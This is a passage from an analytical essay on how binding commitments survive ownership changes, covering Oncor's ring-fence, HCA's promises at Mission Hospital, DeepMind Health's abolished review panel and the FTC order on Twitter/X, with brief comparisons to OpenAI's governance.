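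| Add to Oncor's debt each year | Debt could not exceed the ratio the commission used in setting rates, then 60% debt to 40% equity |
| Borrow on Oncor's credit | No loans between Oncor and its parent's group, no shared credit lines, and no pledging of Oncor's assets for others |
| Overcharge Oncor or buy its assets cheaply | Support services from affiliates at cost, and asset transfers on the terms strangers would agree |
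| Put off investment and repairs | At least $3.6 billion of capital spending from 2008 to 2012, and rebates to customers for poor reliability |
| Fill the board with loyal directors | A majority of independent directors, whom the parent's board could not overrule on dividends, debt, investment or board appointments |
| Blur the line between the companies | Separate boards, headquarters, names, accounts and bank accounts |
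| Have legislators undo the terms | A promise by the parties not to support such legislation |

The dividend limit was a cumulative trigger because it compared total payments since the buyout with total earnings over the same years. The utility in the example would have exceeded it in the first year. But the limit did not apply to money from selling a minority stake in Oncor, which could all go to the owners.

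The reliability rules also had a fixed baseline, comparing the average length and frequency of power cuts with those of 1998 to 2000, so a slow decline would eventually show up even if each year looked much like the one before. But rebates under these rules could not exceed $2 million a year, while postponing 1% of the promised investment, which averaged $720 million a year, would have freed $7.2 million. The spending floor was therefore the stronger protection, although Oncor could spend less if the economy was weaker than expected.

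The directors' independence mattered most, because fixed rules could not determine how much to invest or how large a permitted dividend should be. Independent directors could have no disqualifying ties to the buyers or to the banks that financed the purchase. Ties to a bank stopped counting once it had sold the buyout debt it had underwritten, since it then had less reason to want cash from Oncor. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls share directors.

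Outside investors bought 19.75% of Oncor in 2008 through a company called Texas Transmission. They gained a veto over dividends and, in some circumstances, over investment and operating budgets. This gave Oncor an overseer with its own money at stake. If an affiliate overcharged Oncor by $10, Texas Transmission would bear nearly $2 of the loss and get nothing back. It is a less reliable check on large dividends because it receives almost a fifth of each one.

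Oncor had to report its compliance to the commission every year. For five years it also filed quarterly reports on its earnings and dividends.

### The parent's bankruptcy

The buyers changed TXU's name to Energy Future Holdings. The company owed more than $40 billion and had bet on high natural gas prices, which keep electricity prices up in Texas. Gas prices fell instead, and on 29 April 2014 the company filed for bankruptcy along with many of its subsidiaries, including the intermediate company that held its stake in Oncor.

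Oncor stayed out of its parent's bankruptcy. It invested between $6 billion and $7 billion in its network over about five years and funded the owners' share from retained earnings. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order* (2017) called the ring-fence "critical" to this result.

The commission had designed and enforced these terms, so it had an interest in believing they worked. Oncor also had a steady regulated income, and its parent's creditors wanted it to stay valuable so it would sell for a good price. But that income would not have protected Oncor if it had guaranteed its parent's loans or pledged its power lines as collateral to the parent's lenders. The order forbade both, and a parent desperate for money would have had strong reason to ask for them.

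The ring-fence had one important gap, which was that it limited Oncor's debt but not the debt of its parent companies, whose lenders relied on Oncor's dividends for repayment. As the parent companies' troubles grew, they had more reason to press Oncor for cash, and Oncor's directors had to be able to refuse.

### The Hunt group's bid

Energy Future Holdings could leave bankruptcy only by disposing of its 80% stake in Oncor. A group led by Hunt Consolidated, a Dallas company, was the first buyer to come before the commission. It proposed splitting Oncor into two companies. One would own the wires and rent them to the other, which would employ the staff and run the network. The company that owned the wires would belong to a real estate investment trust, a structure that pays little tax on profits it distributes.

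Such a trust must pay out at least 90% of its income as dividends, and the wires company would have held about 97% of the two companies' income, according to The Texas Tribune (2016). This implies that at least 87% of the business's income would have been paid out as dividends. The rule applies to taxable income, which can be well below the cash a utility brings in, so the wires company could still have kept some money. The directors would have kept their power over dividends, but it would have been much harder to use, because withholding dividends in a bad year might have put the trust's tax status at risk.

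In PR Newswire's *Hunt, Oncor Jointly File Application with Public Utility Commission of Texas*, Hunt promised to maintain a ring-fence around Oncor, cut the debt of the companies above it and keep the existing managers.

On 24 March 2016 the commission approved the bid by two votes to one, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Oncur Buyout Approved* (2016). But it added many conditions. While significant debt remained at the companies above the wires company, a majority of the wires company's disinterested directors (those with no material ties to the owners) had to approve any dividend. They also had to approve any unusual transaction or, in the words of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, "series of transactions" worth more than $10 million. Because the rule covered a series, the owners could not avoid the vote by splitting a $30 million deal into four smaller ones.

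The commission postponed deciding whether customers should share the tax savings, which The Texas Tribune estimated at roughly $250 million a year. In May it issued its *Order Denying Motions for Rehearing* (2016), refusing to reopen the case, and the deal ended that month. The commission had approved the bid on terms that the investors would not accept, though later press reports describe it as rejected.

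### NextEra's objection

In 2016, NextEra Energy, which owns Florida's largest utility, offered $12.2 billion for all of Oncor. This included $9.8 billion for the 80% owned by Oncor's bankrupt parent, and NextEra planned to borrow about $7.5 billion of that.

NextEra wanted to choose all but three of Oncor's directors without restriction and to end the minority owner's veto over dividends and budgets. It said it could not complete the purchase if the commission kept either protection. It planned to link the two companies' credit so that rating agencies would judge them largely as one business, and it needed control over Oncor's cash to do that.

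NextEra had a serious argument. If it borrowed to buy Oncor and the independent directors then stopped the dividends, it would still have to pay interest on its loans. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, NextEra did not want a risk to its credit rating that it could not control, and its chief executive, James Robo, told analysts that "we can't pay $18.7 billion for utility that we can't run." That figure includes Oncor's debt. According to the reporter Jessica DiNapoli, NextEra also argued that customers would benefit because its ownership could raise Oncor's credit rating and remove old debt.

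The commission replied that linking the companies would expose Oncor's customers to NextEra's risks. NextEra would have about $45 billion of debt after the purchase, and Oncor would have to support about 15% of it, or nearly $7 billion. NextEra also built and ran unregulated power plants, whose profits are less certain. The only customer benefit NextEra had quantified was a share of Oncor's interest savings, worth at most $3.2 million a year for four years, or about a dollar a year for each of some 3 million customer accounts.

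Either Oncor's owner or its customers must bear the risk that Oncor will need to keep its cash in a bad year. The ring-fence puts that risk on the owner, which, unlike the customers, can allow for it by paying less for the company or borrowing less to buy it. NextEra's point about control would be stronger if NextEra had no choice about how to finance the purchase.

NextEra asked the commission to drop two protections that determined who would make the decisions the rules left open. With a board of its own choosing, NextEra could have cut investment or raised dividends while keeping every specific promise about loans and accounts. The request could look modest because NextEra also offered a list of at least 67 commitments, more than the 2008 order contained.

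The commission rejected the bid in April 2017. NextEra asked it to reconsider, alleging 14 errors, but did not soften its position on the board or the ring-fence (Utility Dive). The company also complained that the regulators had overstepped their authority and denied it due process, according to Fox Business' *NextEra Energy Seeks New Hearing on Oncor Takeover*. The commission turned NextEra down again in June, and another request that month did not save the deal.

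### Why the commission could refuse

The 2007 law required the buyer, NextEra, to show that its purchase was in the public interest. If it failed, the ring-fence stayed as it was, so the commission didn't have to discover a small change, prove that it did harm and sue to reverse it. NextEra also had to request all the changes it wanted at once, before the purchase, so the commission could judge their combined effect.

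The law also required approval for some sales of small stakes. It applied to any transfer of at least half of a utility's stock, or of "a controlling interest or operational control". The commission ruled that a sale of the 19.75% stake met the second test because the stake's owner could control dividends and veto budgets. With only the 50% threshold, the majority owner could have acquired that stake and its vetoes without review.

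One term favoured buyers by treating a deal as approved if the commission did not decide within 180 days. An understaffed regulator could therefore lose its power over a sale by working too slowly. NextEra applied on 31 October 2016, and the commission filed its order 164 days later, on 13 April 2017.

The commission could also defend the ring-fence by waiting, because the ring-fence had kept Oncor healthy enough to run well without a new owner. The delay hurt the creditors of Energy Future Holdings, who could not collect until the stake was sold. If Oncor had been short of money for repairs, the commission might have had to accept a buyer's terms to get it.

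Keeping the protections may have lowered the price somewhat. NextEra had offered $9.8 billion for the 80% stake without them, and Sempra Energy later paid $9.45 billion with them, less than 4% lower. Other things had changed in the meantime, including a $9 billion offer from Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway that also kept the board independent. Still, NextEra's and Sempra's prices are close enough to suggest that the protections did not make Oncor unsaleable.

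### What Sempra accepted

The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved Sempra's purchase in its March 2018 *Order*, with the agreement of every party to the case. The new terms replaced those of 2008 and were stricter in several ways.

Oncor's board now had 13 members: seven disinterested directors, two current or former Oncor officers, two directors chosen by Sempra and two chosen by the minority owner. Disinterested directors could not have had a material relationship with Sempra or Oncor's other owners in the previous ten years. A committee of only disinterested directors nominated their successors. To stop the group from becoming permanent, new disinterested directors would serve four-year terms, renewable once, and would have to retire at 75.

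Sempra kept some control. Oncor could not appoint or remove its chief executive or finance chief without the votes of both Sempra directors, and needed Sempra's consent for large deals outside its ordinary business.

A majority of the disinterested directors could block any dividend if Oncor needed the money. Dividends would also stop if any one of the three main rating agencies put Oncor's secured debt below BBB, or Baa2 on Moody's scale, and would resume only when the commission allowed it. BBB is one step above the lowest investment-grade rating, so dividends would stop before Oncor's debt became speculative. Under the 2008 order, downgrades had no effect until two agencies rated Oncor below investment grade, and then an affiliate only had to guarantee $170 million of its own bills.

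The order also required Sempra to eliminate the existing debt at the two holding companies above Oncor and keep their debt at zero. Without the commission's approval, Sempra could not take on new debt that depended on Oncor's stock or relied disproportionately on Oncor's revenue.

Other terms covered changes that might not look financial. Oncor needed the commission's approval to change the size, composition or rights of its board, to move its executives, or to change whom they reported to. It also needed approval to materially change the responsibilities of its staff in Texas.

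The budget rule offered less protection against small steps. A majority of the disinterested directors had to approve any investment or maintenance budget more than 10% above or below the previous one. Five annual cuts of 9% would leave only 62% of the original budget (0.91⁵) without ever requiring that vote. If ordinary budgets pass by simple majority, the other six directors would still need one disinterested director's support. A multi-year budget might also reveal the trend. If the rule had used the 2018 budget as its baseline, the second cut would have required the vote, because it would take spending 17% below that level.

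The 2018 order also omitted some earlier protections and set end dates for others. The 2008 order had required annual compliance reports with no end date, but the 2018 order required them for only five years. It no longer included the promise not to lobby against the terms. A new promise to invest at least $7.5 billion expired at the end of 2022, and Sempra's duty to keep at least 51% of Oncor lasted five years. The commission kept its main powers after those dates, but received less of the information that would help it decide when to use them.

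### Sempra's hope of removing the ring-fence

Shortly before the approval, Sempra's chief executive, Debra Reed, told analysts that the company hoped to prove itself a good enough owner to have a key protection eventually removed. Prior (2018) reports in *Oncor Deal with Sempra Nears Completion* that she disliked having "something that other parties in the state don't have", but said Sempra would be fine if the protection stayed.

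A good record is a reasonable ground for relaxing some rules, but it is weak evidence that the ring-fence is unnecessary, because the ring-fence may have helped produce it. The ring-fence is also meant for emergencies, and years of good behaviour in easy conditions do not show whether it would be needed in one. The 2018 order allowed for a request of this kind. During the first five years, Sempra would have had to pay up to $300,000 per case for consultants to advise the commission's staff on such a request.

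Sempra does not appear to have asked, although the press could have missed a request in the commission's files. Sempra still tells investors that ring-fencing measures limit its ability to direct Oncor's management, policies and operations.

Oncor now plans to invest $47.5 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Sempra, more than six times the minimum it promised for 2018 to 2022. Sempra expects rising demand for power to increase that plan by about another 20% (DiGangi (2026), in *Sempra expects 20% increase to Oncor's spending plan, driven by load growth*). An increase that large would need the support of the disinterested directors under the 10% rule. The danger to customers may now be that Oncor builds too much, because they pay a return on whatever the commission lets it include in its rates. The ring-fence was designed mainly to stop an owner from taking money out. After an initial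 contribution in 2018, it gave the commission little power to make Sempra put more in.

Another change of owner could be the next test of Oncor's financial separation. In May 2026 the hedge fund Voss Capital urged Sempra to turn Oncor into a separate public company, according to Hoodline's *Hedge Fund Rabble-Rouser Tells Sempra to Cut Loose Texas Power Giant Oncor* (2026). Sempra's five-year promise to keep its majority stake has expired, but the Texas Utilities Code's *Consideration and Approval of Certain Transactions* still requires the commission to approve in advance any transfer of at least half of a utility's stock.

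## Mission Hospital: promises to keep services open after a nonprofit sale

The Oncor order set numbers for much of what it protected, including debt, investment and power cuts. The agreement that governs Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, relies mostly on a list of services. HCA Healthcare promised not to "discontinue" them for ten years when it bought the hospital's nonprofit owner, Mission Health, in 2019. The agreement set no number of nurses, beds or doctors for emergency or cancer care. The state's attorney general and HCA have been in court since 2023 over whether a service can shrink without HCA breaking that promise.

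### The sale and the attorney general's review

In North Carolina, a charity must notify the attorney general at least 30 days before it sells most of its property, and the attorney general can take another 30 days to review the sale. In September 2018, Mission Health gave notice of its planned sale to HCA, the country's largest hospital company, for about $1.5 billion. The proceeds would go to a new charity, Dogwood Health Trust, which would also enforce HCA's promises.

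Josh Stein, then attorney general, had only "limited authority" over such sales, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care*. His office examined whether the price was fair, whether anyone involved had a conflict of interest and whether the proceeds would stay in charitable use. It also used the review to bargain for better terms. The resulting letter, the Department's *Proposed asset transfer by Mission Health System, Inc. and related charitable corporations* (2019), made Stein's approval conditional on an independent monitor and a right for the attorney general to enforce HCA's main promises. It also barred HCA employees and anyone with a material business relationship with HCA from Dogwood's board.

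The sale closed on 31 January 2019. It covered Mission Hospital and five smaller local hospitals, which received different promises. The table draws on the agreement's text as quoted in the N.C. Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) and in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Key terms before and after Attorney General's Office negotiations*.

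| | Mission Hospital | The five local hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the promise | Ten years | Ten years, up from five in the first version |
| Emergency care | "Generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program" | At McDowell, at least the same state classification as on the day of sale; at the other four, staff able to start life-saving first aid at any hour |
| Other examples | Cancer care, including radiation, surgery and chemotherapy, with no stated level | At McDowell, caesareans within 30 minutes of the decision; at all five, surgery at least as safe and good as the median at similar HCA hospitals |
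| Who can consent to ending a service | An advisory board | A local advisory board and the independent monitor |

HCA could also stop a service if force majeure, an event outside its control, made the service impossible or commercially unreasonable. Stein's office narrowed this exception so that an economic downturn would count only if an officially declared national recession had caused the service material losses for at least three years in a row.

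After January 2029, HCA must continue the services at Mission Hospital until it lacks the qualified doctors or clinical staff to provide them. The part of this exception that the court quotes applies whatever the reason for the shortage, so a hospital that drove its doctors away could free itself from the promise.

Dogwood has the first right to enforce the agreement. If the attorney general thinks Dogwood has failed to act, he must notify Dogwood and wait 40 days before suing on its behalf. The only remedy is specific performance, which means making HCA do what it promised. "There's no monetary penalties or anything like that," Dogwood's lawyer Rachel Ryan told Carolina Public Press. HCA therefore risks little by waiting to be sued, apart from legal costs and bad publicity.

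### Promising a service and promising its level

A hospital owner that promises only to keep an emergency department open can keep that promise even if the department loses half its nurses, though patients may wait much longer. Similarly, a promise to keep a safety committee, such as the one at OpenAI, may not protect the committee's staffing.

The people who negotiated the Mission sale saw this problem. In August 2018, Ronald Paulus, Mission Health's chief executive, told HCA that his board cared about two things: the size of the new foundation and keeping existing services for at least ten years. He had been trying to "keep services as they essentially are today", while HCA wanted to avoid vague obligations. Paulus gave in and accepted a "literal list", writing that he trusted HCA to continue the obvious things it left out. His board's two aims conflicted, because a buyer would probably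 pay less for a hospital it had to staff at a fixed level.

The attorney general's lawyers saw the problem too. During the review, Jennifer Harrod told colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to maintain services at current levels. "That's not what the APA [asset purchase agreement] says," she wrote. Stein's office nevertheless left the list for Mission Hospital unchanged. It may have thought the reference to the trauma programme was enough, or used its bargaining power on the local hospitals, where the original promises were shorter and often just named a service.

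The local hospitals' terms show that the parties could write promises about the level of service, although some were weak. The median of HCA's similar hospitals is a weak standard because HCA could lower it by cutting surgical staff at all of them. McDowell's emergency classification is a better baseline because it refers to a fixed date.

### What happened to emergency and cancer care

Two Mission employees gave sworn statements about nurse staffing. One said that intensive care nurses used to have at most two patients each and now often had three. Emergency department nurses had gone from three patients each before the sale to routinely having four, plus patients in the hallways. The hospital had also opened a new processing area, where one or two nurses could be responsible for 20 to 40 patients.

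The attorney general's office used these statements in its lawsuit. They describe what two people saw and are not a full count of shifts. HCA's evidence was milder, with Mission's chief nursing officer testifying that intensive care exceeded the trauma programme's limit fewer than four times a month in 2023. But the attorney general's expert, the physician Kia Parsi, called the emergency department's staffing plan that year the lowest he had ever seen.

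Federal inspectors, who were not parties to the lawsuit, also found too few nurses in the emergency department. After investigating incidents from 2022 and 2023, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) declared "immediate jeopardy", one of its most serious findings, which can cause a hospital to lose its federal funding. The investigation linked four deaths over two years to failures of care, according to Asheville Watchdog's *New Attorney General Says He Will Keep Fighting HCA in Court*. CMS was enforcing federal standards rather than the purchase agreement, so its findings are strong evidence of poor care but do not establish a breach of the agreement.

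The decline in cancer care began with doctors leaving. In September 2023 the North Carolina Department of Justice (2023) wrote to HCA that Messino Cancer Group, whose doctors worked at Mission under contract, had concluded it could no longer safely treat adults with leukaemia or lymphoma as inpatients there. The group later left, and an oncologist employed by the hospital resigned. Oncologists employed by Mission saw 128 new cancer patients in December 2022 and 10 in December 2023. These figures cover only two months, and some patients may have seen other doctors. Albert Quiery, whom HCA had recruited to rebuild the programme, said he could not keep the oncologists he hired, partly because of staffing problems that raised concerns about patient safety.

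### The monitor and its replacement

The independent monitor checks HCA's compliance for Dogwood every year. In November 2023, HCA's lawyers wrote that the monitor had confirmed compliance "every single year since 2019", according to Healthcare Dive. The attorney general sued five weeks later. A monitor that checks only whether listed services still exist can truthfully report compliance while those services shrink.

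In April 2024 Dogwood replaced the first monitor, Gibbins Advisors, with Affiliated Monitors. Carolina Public Press reports that Dogwood also widened the job to include more contact with the public and the attorney general's office. The new firm has reported "potential non-compliance" in each of its three annual reviews. Its first review covered 2023, the year of the events in the lawsuit, so the findings do not prove that Gibbins had been careless. The repeated findings on emergency and cancer care also add little independent evidence. Jerry Coyne, who leads the monitoring team, said the team keeps listing them because the court has not resolved the dispute, according to 828newsNOW.

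Its latest review, released in July 2026, gave a new and more revealing example. HCA had promised to continue a rehabilitation programme for injured workers, but the programme treated nobody after 1 April 2025. HCA said it had not discontinued the programme, because it had lost a contract with an employer and could resume if it won new ones. The monitor called the programme "functionally discontinued" after nine months without a patient. Dogwood officials had understood HCA to mean that a service continues as long as some patients receive it, but HCA was now describing a service with no patients as continuing.

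The process is also slow. The monitor reports in July on the previous calendar year, and the attorney general then has time to respond. Dogwood planned to send HCA formal notice by 28 October 2026, almost 19 months after the last patient.

Clifford (2026) reports that the monitor also had trouble getting records. HCA claimed that some were privileged or proprietary, which Coyne said it had a right to do, but simply declined to produce others. HCA said it had provided everything the monitor requested.

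The process has produced some results. After the monitor questioned HCA's policy on charity care, the company made changes, and the concern does not appear in the latest report. HCA also extended its commitment to provide surgery at Highlands-Cashiers, one of the local hospitals, after talks with Dogwood and the attorney general's office. Both problems were easier to identify and fix than a general loss of staff.

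In January 2026, CMS issued its fourth immediate jeopardy finding against Mission and gave the hospital until 26 July to show that it was following a plan of correction or lose Medicare and Medicaid funding. That threat is far stronger than anything in the purchase agreement, but carrying it out could close services the agreement is meant to protect.

### HCA's defence and the 2026 ruling

Stein sued on Dogwood's behalf on 14 December 2023, and Jeff Jackson took over the case when he became attorney general. HCA's main defence is that the agreement is "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required", as Jones reports in *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*. On 27 July 2026, Judge Julianna Theall Earp ruled on both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial.

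| Issue | Attorney general's position | HCA's position | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall not discontinue" | HCA must keep services at least at the level before the sale | HCA must not eliminate a service completely | Ambiguous, so left for trial |
| "Provision" of services | HCA must do everything needed to provide them | HCA must supply the space, equipment and staff for doctors who choose to use them | For the attorney general |
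| Complex blood cancers | Cancer care includes them | Negotiators deleted "hematology" from a draft list | Left for trial |
| First chemotherapy treatments | HCA had no reliable way to provide them after the doctors left | A qualified oncologist remained, and nobody showed that Mission refused a patient | Left for trial |
| Emergency nurse staffing | Too low to match the trauma programme | Mission kept its Level II designation throughout 2023 | Left for trial |
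| Ear, nose and throat surgery | Coverage had gaps | The attorney general had no evidence | For HCA |

HCA has a reasonable case on the first point. Mission's board asked for broader wording, failed to get it and sold anyway, and a court should not give a seller terms it could not win in negotiation. But HCA's reading would let it meet a ten-year promise to a whole region by treating a few patients. HCA pointed out that Mission had treated at least four patients with complex blood cancers since 2023. The attorney general argues that HCA "constructively" discontinues a service if the service becomes so poor that patients cannot or will not use it. The Dow Jones agreement included a similar rule, on constructive termination, that protected editors at *The Wall Street Journal*, but the Mission agreement has no such wording.

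The attorney general could make a more specific argument from the trauma wording, because the American College of Surgeons publishes standards for each level of trauma centre, including a limit of two patients per intensive care nurse. Judge Earp wrote that a court could find that exceeding this limit about 48 times a year was not "generally consistent" with the programme. HCA replied that a hospital can exceed the limit without automatically losing its designation. The designation is a weak check, since North Carolina renews it only every four years.

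HCA won on ear, nose and throat surgery because the attorney general's lawyers identified no admissible evidence of gaps in coverage in 2023. A newspaper had reported that seven specialists stopped working at Mission in January 2022, but the judge treated the article as hearsay, and it did not cover 2023. If HCA had been required to send the monitor monthly records of surgical coverage, they would have shown whether there were gaps.

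HCA also tried to use Harrod's email to stop the attorney general from arguing that the agreement protects service levels. The judge refused to decide this without a trial, because it was unclear whether Stein had shared Harrod's view or whether HCA had relied on it. But she held that such a defence was possible, since the attorney general was enforcing a contractual right rather than exercising a power of government. This is a weakness of oversight by negotiated contract. The attorney general obtained promises that the law alone did not give him, but he has to enforce them much as a private party would, and his staff's doubts can be used as evidence against him.

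The case had no trial date by August, according to McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*, and Judge Earp was about to retire. North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority* (2026) reports that in October HCA disputed the state's authority to enforce the agreement at all. State senator Julie Mayfield, who leads a group that wants a nonprofit to take over Mission, called this "grasping at straws". The two sides had already disagreed over whether the attorney general gave Dogwood proper notice before suing. More than three-quarters of the ten-year term has now passed without a ruling on what HCA's central promise means.

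### A promise defined by level

A staffing floor would have made part of this dispute much simpler. For example, a hospital might have 100,000 emergency visits in the year before its sale and the equivalent of 120 full-time emergency nurses, or 1.2 nurses per 1,000 visits. If the buyer promises to stay within 10% of that ratio, the floor is 1.08. A few years later, 112 nurses handle 110,000 visits, which is about 1.02 per 1,000. The buyer has broken its promise, even though it cut only 7% of the nurses and visits rose by only 10%. The overseer can show this without proving a motive, finding an injured patient or arguing about the word "discontinue".

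But the buyer could also meet the floor by treating fewer patients. With 100 nurses and 100,000 visits, it would have 1.0 nurses per 1,000 visits, which is below the floor. If long waits then drove 8,000 visits to other hospitals, the figure would rise to 1.09 and the buyer would comply. It could also count managers as emergency nurses, replace experienced staff with new graduates, or move nurses from wards that have no floor. If the floor applied to a yearly average, the buyer could meet it despite empty night shifts. The buyer might also treat the tolerance as a target, since it could cut 12 of the original 120 nurses immediately without breaking its promise.

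The measure would also not reflect delays elsewhere in the hospital. If a shortage of beds upstairs kept each patient in the emergency department for six hours instead of four, the nurses would have 50% more patients at any moment, but the number of nurses per 1,000 visits would stay the same. This kind of crowding could leave patients in hallways, as Mission's staff described.

A fixed ratio can also block improvements. A hospital that sends patients with minor injuries to a clinic run by physician assistants might need fewer emergency nurses and treat everyone faster. In a national nursing shortage, the buyer might be unable to hire enough nurses to meet the ratio at any reasonable wage, and an exception for shortages would revive the argument over who caused the shortage.

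Also measuring waiting times and the share of patients who leave without treatment would catch some of these problems, because a hospital that drove patients away would do badly on both. Falling below the floor could then trigger a review instead of an automatic breach, and the hospital could try to show that patients were doing as well with fewer nurses. The hospital would have to produce the evidence, whereas at Mission the attorney general has had to gather it through a lawsuit.

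## DeepMind Health and X: reorganization with and without a binding order

HCA is still the company that signed the Mission agreement, and the dispute is over what its promises mean. A reorganization can raise a more basic problem, because the company that made a promise may no longer exist in its old form. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind moved its main health team into Google and ended the outside panel that monitored it. Twitter became X in 2023, but a federal order bound its successors, so X has had to ask to be released from it.

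### DeepMind Health's review panel

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. The next year DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, and in February 2016 it founded DeepMind Health. Its main product was Streams, a mobile app that alerted doctors and nurses to signs of sudden kidney damage. The Royal Free gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for the project, and in July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the hospitals had broken the law by doing so.

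DeepMind Health announced a panel of nine independent reviewers when it launched. They included the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, and Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote that the company needed people "to yell at us".

The first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) describes its members' "almost unfettered access" to the company's work. They signed no secrecy agreements and could speak to the press whenever they wished. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. Their only duty was to publish an annual report.

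The panel therefore had better access and more freedom to speak than many regulators. But it could not block a project or a data transfer, and nothing stopped the company from abolishing it. The Dow Jones committee, by comparison, could sue to enforce its decisions.

In 2017 the reviewers treated the Royal Free's patient data as their most important subject and commissioned a legal opinion on it. They wanted DeepMind Health to meet a higher standard than other holders of medical data because of its link to Google. They also worried that DeepMind Health did not understand how complex the hospitals' problems were.

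In its second report, published in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet, Google's parent, told it to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. DeepMind Health's website promised that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The reviewers asked whether anyone could rely on this, since a breast-screening project was already going to use Google's cloud storage. They thought the storage was secure but wanted the company to explain what "connected" meant.

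They recommended that DeepMind Health specify what data it could ever transfer to the rest of Alphabet. They also asked it to find ways to make its public commitments hold after a change of leadership or a decision by its owners, even where those commitments were not legally binding.

### The Streams team joins Google

Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. The company said the panel had been designed for a British business and was unlikely to suit a product becoming part of a global effort.

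The panel could have continued until Google appointed the different reviewers that a wider business may well need, and its main concern had just become much more pressing. Because the panel existed under company policy, DeepMind could end it without asking patients, hospitals or a regulator.

Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free project, accused DeepMind of breaking its promise to keep patients' records away from Google. Dominic King, who led the Streams team, replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and would decide how it was used. Under British data protection law, a hospital can hire a company to process records on its instructions, and the company cannot use them for its own purposes. The reviewers had found clear restrictions in DeepMind's contracts on how it could use the data.

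King's reply answers the fear that Google would use medical records to sell advertising, and Powles did not show that Google had done so. But the website's promise seemed to go further. A patient could easily have understood it to mean that Google would not run the service at all.

The contracts also survived the reorganization better than the panel did. Each hospital had to agree to move its contract to Google, and in 2019 Yeovil District Hospital declined. Hospitals could refuse because they were parties to the contracts, a right that patients who had relied on the website did not have.

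### The two orders on Twitter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, first put Twitter under an order in March 2011. Hackers had broken into Twitter's systems, and the FTC charged that the company had misled users about its security. The order required Twitter to run a security programme for twenty years and, during that time, to tell the truth about how it protected private information. Outsiders would assess the programme every two years for the first ten years.

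Between May 2013 and September 2019, Twitter helped advertisers target users through phone numbers and email addresses that those users had supplied to secure their accounts. Twitter disclosed this in October 2019. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) accused it of violating the 2011 order. The company paid $150 million and accepted both a stricter FTC order, issued on 26 May 2022, and the *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2022) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

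The new FTC order, attached to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), added a privacy programme to the security programme. Before launching a product that posed a material risk to private data, Twitter had to write a review covering 14 items, such as what data it would collect and who would receive that data. The table compares this order with DeepMind's panel.

| | DeepMind Health's panel | The FTC's 2022 order |
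|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | DeepMind Health, by its own choice | Twitter and its "successors and assigns" |
| Who chooses the outside reviewers | The company chose the first nine | The company proposes an assessor, and an FTC official can refuse |
| Access to information | Whatever the company allows | The assessor gets all relevant material that isn't legally privileged, and the FTC can demand records and testimony within 14 days |
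| What the public sees | An annual report | No report is required |
| If the company is reorganized | No rule | It must tell the FTC within 14 days of a change that may affect its duties |
| Who can end the arrangement | The company | The FTC |

The order lasts until May 2042. If the government sues over a violation before then, the twenty-year term restarts from the date of that complaint, unless the suit fails. A violation can therefore prolong the order, whereas Comcast's conditions expired on schedule despite the long dispute with Bloomberg.

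### The purchase and the loss of compliance staff

Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter a month before the FTC issued the order, and completed the purchase five months after it, on 27 October 2022. The general counsel's post was vacant from that day. The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on 9 November, and the chief privacy officer resigned the next day. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the workforce had fallen from just under 8,000 people to about 1,500.

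David Roque of Ernst & Young, the firm assessing Twitter's programme, later testified that the whole internal audit team and the compliance functions were gone. Ernst & Young resigned early in 2023. The order required Twitter to put a "qualified employee or employees" in charge of the programme, but it set no minimum number of staff. It required the company to report a wave of resignations only if a designated contact for the FTC was among those leaving.

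Suppose a company launches 200 features a year, and ten reviewers spend 16,000 hours checking them, or 80 hours on each. If seven reviewers leave and the launches continue at the same rate, the remaining three have 24 hours for each feature. They can still write a report on all 14 items every time, but they will have less time to question the engineers or test their answers. An assessor would have to judge the quality of the reports to notice the difference.

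Experienced staff may also refuse improper requests. In December 2022 Musk invited journalists to examine Twitter's internal messages for the Twitter Files. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote to Congress in February 2024 that Musk had told employees to give an outsider full access to Twitter's systems, but that long-serving security staff instead had employees search the systems for the journalists. If Khan's account is right, Twitter complied with the order partly because people who understood it had not yet left.

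Even under the old staff, Twitter misused its users' contact details for more than six years while the 2011 order was in force. Peiter Zatko, its former head of security, alleged in 2022 that it had never fully complied with that order. X Corp. argues that its new managers have built a much better programme. FTI Consulting, which replaced Ernst & Young with the FTC's approval, found that X "implemented and maintained" the required programme from May 2023 to May 2025. X Corp. asked the FTC to keep FTI's assessment confidential, so outsiders cannot see how FTI tested the programme or what weaknesses it found.

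### Who the order binds now

Twitter, Inc. merged into X Corp. on 15 March 2023. The order's successor clause, which binds whoever later takes over the business, covered X Corp. without any new agreement. In an ordinary merger, the surviving company inherits the old one's duties anyway. Such a clause matters more in an asset sale, because the buyer can often take the assets without the seller's obligations.

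In July 2023, X Corp. asked the federal court in San Francisco to end or modify the order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused both requests that November, so the new owner remained bound by an agreement that the previous managers had signed.

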